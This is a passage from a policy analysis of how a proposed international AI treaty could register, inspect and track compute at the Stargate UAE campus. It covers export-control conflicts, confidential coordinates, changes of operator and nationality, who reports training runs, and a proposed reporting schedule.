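Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are probably the most valuable secret in the hall and the easiest to protect during a count, because they are stored in memory and on disks, where nobody can read them by walking past. The danger is what visitors might bring, such as a storage device or a transmitter left behind a rack. Oracle could hold phones at the door and lend the team a simple scanner. But if AI inspectors had the same diplomatic protections as chemical inspectors, which cover their papers and approved equipment, Oracle could not search a notebook on the way out. An AI treaty could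 instead require that notes and equipment stay at the site until both sides have checked them.

The layout of the chips is harder to hide, because anyone in the aisle can see how Oracle arranges and connects its racks. Panels could cover the cables inside the hall but should leave visible any that pass through its walls, since a link to the next hall can turn two declared clusters into one.

Inspectors could see customer data mainly on screens and in records. Oracle could log off the screens and replace customers' names in the records with numbers, unless the inspection concerned who the customers were.

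### Would showing a server count as an export?

US law could prevent foreign inspectors from looking inside the server racks. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates the "release" of technology as well as shipments of goods. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, this includes letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code. A closed rack or a serial number reveals very little, but an open server might reveal more, and training code could be controlled source code.

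If an inspection involves a release, the inspector's nationality matters. BIS lets an authorized company abroad show technology to someone from a third country if exporting it to that person's country would need no license or would qualify for an exception. A Japanese inspector might need no license where a Chinese one would. The other exemptions mostly cover a company's own regular employees, not inspectors.

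In the online edition of the federal regulations, eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* exempts technology released when foreign members of a chemical inspection team look at American equipment, provided that business information stays confidential. The exemption for the International Atomic Energy Agency covers only goods and software. There is no exemption for an AI treaty body because no such body exists.

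Commerce could copy the chemical inspectors' exemption for AI inspectors, but that alone would not be enough for Chinese inspectors. The July 2026 version of eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* allows only a short list of exemptions for advanced AI chips and related technology going to China, and the chemical inspectors' exemption is not on it. Commerce would have to amend § 740.2 as well as the section containing the chemical exemption. Until it did, Oracle might have a treaty duty to open a server and face an American penalty for doing so. Core42 would have the same problem, because US controls still apply to American technology after it leaves the country.

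### Coordinates in wartime

Iran's video about Stargate UAE showed a map with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location near Al Dhafra Air Base had not been public before. The threat was credible because Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the attacks on its data centers.

Declaring the coordinates of the two finished buildings would add little to the danger, because Iran already has the location and anyone can buy satellite images of a construction site this large. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state requesting a challenge inspection gives the site's coordinates to the nearest second if possible, which is about 30 meters and less precise than a good satellite image.

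Other parts of a declaration would be more useful to an attacker. The illustrative clause on common infrastructure in the previous section would require the UAE to list the substations, generators and chillers that serve several operators. With that list, Iran could try to stop several halls by hitting one substation. Satellites might miss a hall underground or inside a mountain, but its declared coordinates and a diagram of its entrances could reveal it.

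Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in the START I treaty, which included a classified agreement on coordinates and site diagrams. It let the United States and the Soviet Union exchange the locations of their strategic weapons without publishing the details. A confidential annex would work better for Abu Dhabi in one respect. Each superpower gave coordinates to its most likely attacker, whereas Iran would receive nothing if only the Technical Body, the United States and China held the annex. The UAE would still have to trust all three not to leak it. If Iran joined the treaty, the Technical Body might also propose Iranian inspectors, and the UAE would need to reject them in time.

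The most sensitive sites could have more protection. In one possible arrangement, not taken from any existing draft, the UAE would declare the number of chips in a mountain hall and deposit the hall's coordinates in a sealed file. The Technical Body would open the file only after calling an inspection. It would also hold a digital fingerprint of the file so that it could detect any change to the contents.

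War also gives the host a reason to keep inspectors out. A missile alert would justify delaying a visit, but the host could also use one as a pretext. A treaty could allow a short postponement on condition that cameras or inspectors kept watching the exits.

A confidential annex would not remove every conflict between secrecy and inspection. Scher and colleagues' draft bans deliberate concealment that impedes monitoring by satellite and other remote means. A hall inside a mountain impedes such monitoring, though the UAE could reply that it put the hall there to protect it from missiles rather than to evade inspection. The draft also allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, so a military hall might get cameras and sealed meters instead of most visits by foreign inspectors.

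The reported plan to spread the campus across the country would be harder to reconcile with the draft treaty. Members may not keep chips in more places than inspectors can monitor, and the Technical Body may order them to consolidate their chips further. Scher and colleagues favor concentration partly because it makes chips easier to disable if a state breaks the treaty, but concentration would also make the chips easier for Iran to destroy.

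## What happens when capacity is rented, sold or moved?

The invented ledger lists one operator for each hall, and one home state for each operator, as of a single day. Later, investors could buy G42, Oracle could rent a hall to a ministry, trucks could take chips to another emirate, or the armed forces could take over a building. Most of these events would change the register even though no chips would move.

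The examples below are also invented and use the same ten halls of 50,000 chips. Oracle runs halls 1 to 8, and Core42 runs halls 9 and 10. Under the model clause, the UAE declares all ten, and the United States also declares those that American companies operate.

| Event | Entry before | Entry after | Who gives notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company buys G42 | UAE: halls 1–10. US: halls 1–8 | UAE: halls 1–10. US: halls 1–10 | Both governments, after G42 tells them |
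| A ministry buys cloud service from Oracle for all of hall 3 | Operator: Oracle | Operator: Oracle. Main user: the ministry | US, from Oracle's records |
| A ministry leases hall 3 and runs it | Declared by the UAE and the US | Declared by the UAE | Both governments |
| Core42 leases hall 9 to an American laboratory, which runs it | Declared by the UAE | Declared by the UAE and the US | Both governments |
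| Oracle moves 10,000 chips from hall 2 to Fujairah | Hall 2: 50,000 chips | Hall 2: 40,000 chips. Fujairah: 10,000 | UAE; the US confirms |
| The Emirati armed forces take over hall 10 | Operator: Core42 | Operator: armed forces. Still 50,000 chips | UAE |

### G42 becomes an American company

G42's exemption from US chip licensing runs out in April 2027, which gives it a practical reason to change nationality. If an American company bought it, the Emirati-run capacity in the ledger would fall from 200 megawatts to zero, even though the same technicians would still look after the same 100,000 chips. The UAE would also stop declaring Core42's 80 megawatts in Texas and New York, because it would no longer be the operator's home state.

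Whether a deal has this effect depends on which test of nationality is used. The table applies four tests to three possible deals. In all three deals, G42's head office and managers stay in Abu Dhabi.

| Test | Three US companies buy 20% each | One US company buys 60% | A new US holding company takes over G42, and Emirati owners keep the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's own headquarters | UAE | UAE | UAE |
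| Majority ownership | US | US | UAE |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | UAE | US | US |
| Day-to-day control | UAE | UAE | UAE |

With three equal buyers, no single American company controls G42, so G42 is its own ultimate parent and remains Emirati. The holding company in the last column makes G42 American under the parent test only if no other company controls the holding company. If Sheikh Tahnoon held his stake through an Emirati company that controlled the holding company, the ultimate parent would be in Abu Dhabi and G42 would still be Emirati.

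The American export guidance of May 2026, as quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), combines two of these tests. It covers a company if either its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's is in a restricted country. This works for a restriction because it doesn't matter if a company meets both conditions. In a treaty, the same test would give G42 two home states after a 60 percent sale, and both would declare its halls as their own.

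Ownership tests require tracing shareholders, and governments can change them at short notice. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed companies to businesses at least half owned by those companies. It suspended the change that November, and the suspension now runs until January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A treaty that borrowed its definition of ownership from American law would have changed with it.

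Day-to-day control is the test closest to what a treaty is meant to regulate, but it is the hardest to prove from documents. Going by where the ultimate parent has its headquarters is a reasonable compromise, as long as the site total comes from the host's list and no share sale can change that total.

During a handover, the old home state should remain responsible until the new one confirms in writing that it has taken over. Suppose the sale closes on March 28, the UAE removes halls 9 and 10 from its list of Emirati-run halls on April 1, and the US government, still reviewing the contract, does not add them to its own list until July 1. Under a pure home-state rule, 100,000 chips would be missing from the register for three months.

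### Renting a hall

If the ministry in the table buys cloud service, Oracle still runs the machines, issues the accounts and can lock the ministry out. Oracle therefore remains the operator, even if the Emirati government uses every chip in the hall. If the ministry instead leases the racks and takes over the administrator accounts, it decides who may use the computers. The ministry then becomes the operator, and the American list falls from 800 to 700 megawatts.

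This second arrangement shows a fault in the model clause, which defines the operator as a company. The fault does no harm in Abu Dhabi, because the UAE, as host, declares the hall. But if the ministry leased a hall in Texas, the UAE would have no duty to declare it. The definition should cover government agencies too.

Core42's lease of hall 9 to an American laboratory usefully adds a second report on the hall. The Emirates already reported it, and the United States must now do so too, from the laboratory's records. If the laboratory had only bought cloud service, there would still be only the Emirati report.

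### Who reports a training run?

Training runs can begin and end between two quarterly declarations. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a reporting threshold of 10²² operations and a ban at 10²⁴. At 40 percent of top speed, a hall of 50,000 B200 chips would pass the first threshold in under four minutes and the second in about six hours. A run therefore has to be reported before it starts, and it must be clear who is responsible for reporting it.

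Suppose OpenAI staff in San Francisco start a run in hall 7, where Khazna is the landlord, G42 owns the chips and Oracle is the operator. The draft makes each state responsible for runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction".

| Company | Within UAE jurisdiction? | Within US jurisdiction? | What it knows about the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khazna | Yes | No | The hall's power use |
| G42 | Yes | No | Which chips it owns there |
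| Oracle | Yes, for its work in Abu Dhabi | Yes | The customer, the number of chips and the hours |
| OpenAI | Arguable: the run is there, the staff are not | Yes | Code, data and number of operations |

If OpenAI counts as carrying out the run, the United States must report it. The UAE could say in good faith that OpenAI's staff are outside its jurisdiction, or claim jurisdiction over the run because the calculations happen in its territory. If Oracle counts as carrying out the run, because its machines perform the calculations, both states must report it. The draft's wording allows all of these readings.

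The worst case is a user from a country outside the treaty. If a laboratory from such a country rented hall 7 from Oracle, and the treaty counted only the user as carrying out the run, perhaps no state would have to report it, even though it would take place in one member state on machines operated by a company from another.

The user's home state is the best choice to file the full report, because only the user has everything the report must contain. OpenAI's code would then not go through the Emirati ministries, though the treaty body could still pass it on to them.

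Oracle should have the smaller duty of telling both governments the hall, the number of chips and the planned hours. It should also refuse to start a declared training run until the customer supplies a reference number for the approved report. If the user's home state is outside the treaty, the duty to file should pass to the operator's home state, or to the host if the operator's home state is outside too. Oracle would then have to get the code from its customer or turn the work down.

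A customer could also split one run between Oracle and Core42 so that neither operator saw more than half of it. The treaty body could add the two parts together if both operators' notices carried the same reference number. A customer who lied about the work or gave each operator a different number would defeat this check, and inspectors would then have to rely on power readings and network limits.

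The treaty also needs to define "user". An Emirati ministry might upload its court records to an OpenAI service that adapts a model to them, with OpenAI supplying the code and deciding how the training works. If the user is whoever controls the training code, the United States would have to report this training, even though the ministry supplied the data.

### A duty that follows use

The United States already has a rule that depends on who uses the chips. For years, American export law restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but not the rental of the same chips abroad. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The interim rule of November 2026 narrowed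 that exception to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule's title could mislead treaty drafters because, under an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" to mean ordinary artificial intelligence. A treaty to prevent superintelligence would therefore need its own definition of the term.

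The rule's threshold of 12 million units of processing performance equals about 330 B200s, or fewer than five racks. In a hypothetical case, the Dubai branch of a Chinese retailer rents 200 B200s from Oracle in hall 4 in March and 400 in June. The June contract exceeds the threshold, so it needs a license even though the chips haven't moved and Oracle still owns them. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommendation systems, so the retailer wouldn't need a license to use the chips to recommend products to shoppers, but it would need one to train a language model on them.

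Splitting the order by renting 200 chips in Abu Dhabi and 200 in Dubai would not help the retailer if the data centers were linked. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It also would not matter if Oracle had bought the chips second-hand, because the control applies to whoever has them now.

A treaty could copy the way this rule accounts for changes of customer and counts linked sites together. The rule also gives data centers already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. A treaty would need a similar transition period for contracts signed before it took effect.

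Other features of the American control would not work well in a treaty. When use changes, the duty to get a license falls on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". In hall 7, G42 is the owner and Oracle the operator, so each could assume that the other had applied. The control also depends on "knowledge", which in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Oracle would have a defense if a customer had hidden its Chinese parent company well, but the treaty's register would still be wrong.

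The reporting terms are narrower than the control on use. The rule's summary mentions reporting only for shipments to American companies in five other countries, such as Indonesia, and Morrison Foerster notes that the duty falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. For Abu Dhabi, the main document the new control produces is a license application to the US government, which an operator that stays below the threshold does not have to file.

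The threshold is also unsuitable for limiting training because it measures how much computing a customer can use at once, whereas the draft treaty counts total operations. A customer with 330 B200s, just under the American threshold, could pass 10²² operations in about nine hours and 10²⁴ in 39 days. The register could use a capacity threshold to decide which large customers to list, but training runs need a separate rule that applies to customers of any size.

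### Chips on the road

Under the reported plan to spread the campus across the UAE, chips that would have moved between halls would move between sites. Suppose Oracle sends 10,000 chips from hall 2 to a new site in Fujairah. The draft's notice rule requires the UAE to tell the treaty body at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. If the trucks leave on March 31 and arrive on April 2, the chips will be at neither site during the quarterly count at noon on April 1. They should therefore stay listed under hall 2, marked as in transit, until inspectors or cameras at Fujairah confirm their arrival.

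American rules would not fill this gap. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required certain approved companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to a copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile. That requirement would not have covered a move from Abu Dhabi to Fujairah, because both are in the UAE.

Taken literally, the 14-day rule also applies to a technician who carries a spare chip from hall 2 to hall 3. If 5 percent of the ledger's 500,000 chips needed replacing each year, technicians would make nearly 70 replacements a day. The operator should record moves inside a site in a log that inspectors can read. Advance notice should be required only when chips leave the site or pass to another operator.

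War is a better reason for an exception. If missiles were falling near Al Dhafra, the UAE could not wait two weeks to move its chips to safety. A treaty could allow an emergency move if the UAE gave notice within 48 hours of completing it, as the INF Treaty did for ordinary missile moves. The treaty body would then count the chips at the new site, so the UAE would gain little time by faking an emergency.

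Small sites would be easier to assign if each had one operator, because a meter at the fence would measure only that operator's use and nobody could blame an unexplained residual on a neighbor. But the total uncertainty might not shrink. If the remaining 4 gigawatts were split among 40 sites of 100 megawatts, a 1 percent error at each would be only 1 megawatt, but if all the errors were in the same direction, they would add up to 40 megawatts, enough to power 20,000 chips.

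Inspection would be harder if the capacity were spread across many sites. A team can walk through ten halls on one campus in a few days. If it instead visited ten of 40 sites a year, chosen at random, it would have a 25 percent chance of reaching any particular site that year. The state could also move undeclared chips out of a site before the team arrived. A full rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and has cooling pipes attached, so clearing 70 racks overnight would be difficult, but removing a few trays would not. It would help to ban all moves between sites once inspectors name their destination, if cameras covered the exits.

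The mountain sites would also require the federal government to collect power records from more than one utility to check its own declaration. The UAE's mountains are mainly in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, and a different company distributes electricity there than in Abu Dhabi.

### A hall for the armed forces

If the Emirati armed forces took over hall 10 from Core42, the transfer would probably leave no record under American export rules, because the armed forces' exemption in the Federal Register rule of July 2026 also covers transfers inside the UAE. A transfer to a defense contractor might show up in a license application, because contractors have no exemption.

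Some AI agreements, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, exclude national defense. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have to be stricter, because an army could build the kind of AI the agreement is meant to prevent. Their summary of the rule on monitored facilities makes no exception for armies. Hall 10 alone holds about 115,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 7,200 times the threshold for a covered cluster. Exempting this hall would leave the treaty with little effect in the UAE.

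Suppose the UAE moved hall 10 to a military budget and dropped it from the declaration. The declared chip total would fall from 500,000 to 450,000. The United States would have no entry to compare, since Core42's halls appear only on the Emirati list. The omission would be easier to detect in the power accounts. In the earlier example with separate figures for racks and cooling, each hall's racks drew 80 megawatts, so the residual would jump from 10 to 90 megawatts, far more than meter error could explain. But if the same hall were inside a mountain, with its own generators and cooling, it might not appear in anyone's accounts.

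Nuclear safeguards offer a compromise. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a state may take material out of inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. The state must tell the IAEA first and keep it informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. The AI equivalent would be to keep hall 10 in the register, with its 50,000 chips in the national total and its location in the confidential annex.

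That compromise is weaker for chips than for submarine fuel, because a submarine reactor is hard to convert to another use, while a military hall can switch from logistics software to a banned training run in minutes. The UAE should be able to hide what its army's models are for, but not whether the hall is training one. Sealed meters and network limits could give inspectors some assurance about training without showing them the work itself.

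If the US Air Force took over a hall instead, the United States would declare the equipment and be responsible for it, and the UAE would report that the hall existed. This division of duties would follow the pattern of earlier treaties.

### What to record, and how often

A quarterly count alone would miss a transfer that is reversed before the next count. If Oracle handed hall 3 to another operator on January 2 and took it back on March 30, the counts on January 1 and April 1 would both show an Oracle hall with 50,000 chips. In the 87 days between, the other operator could have carried out more than 300 training runs of 10²⁴ operations. Recording everything would be no better, because cloud customers come and go by the hour and the treaty body would receive more entries than anyone could check.

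The following schedule is a proposal, built from the cases above.

| When | What goes into the register |
|---|---|
| Before the event | Training runs above 10²² operations; a new operator; a transfer to or from the armed forces; a fast network link between operators or sites; and, 14 days ahead, any move of chips off a site |
| Within 48 hours | The arrival of a shipment; the completion of an emergency move |
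| Within ten days | A change in an operator's headquarters or ultimate parent; a customer rising above or falling below 12 million units of processing performance |
| Every quarter | A full chip count for each hall, with its owner, operator and main users, and a summary of the log of moves inside the site |

The operator and the armed forces have to give notice before a handover because a new operator could start a banned run within hours of taking control. Notice of a share sale can wait ten days because companies usually keep such deals secret until they sign them, and a short delay does little harm while the host's list still includes every hall.
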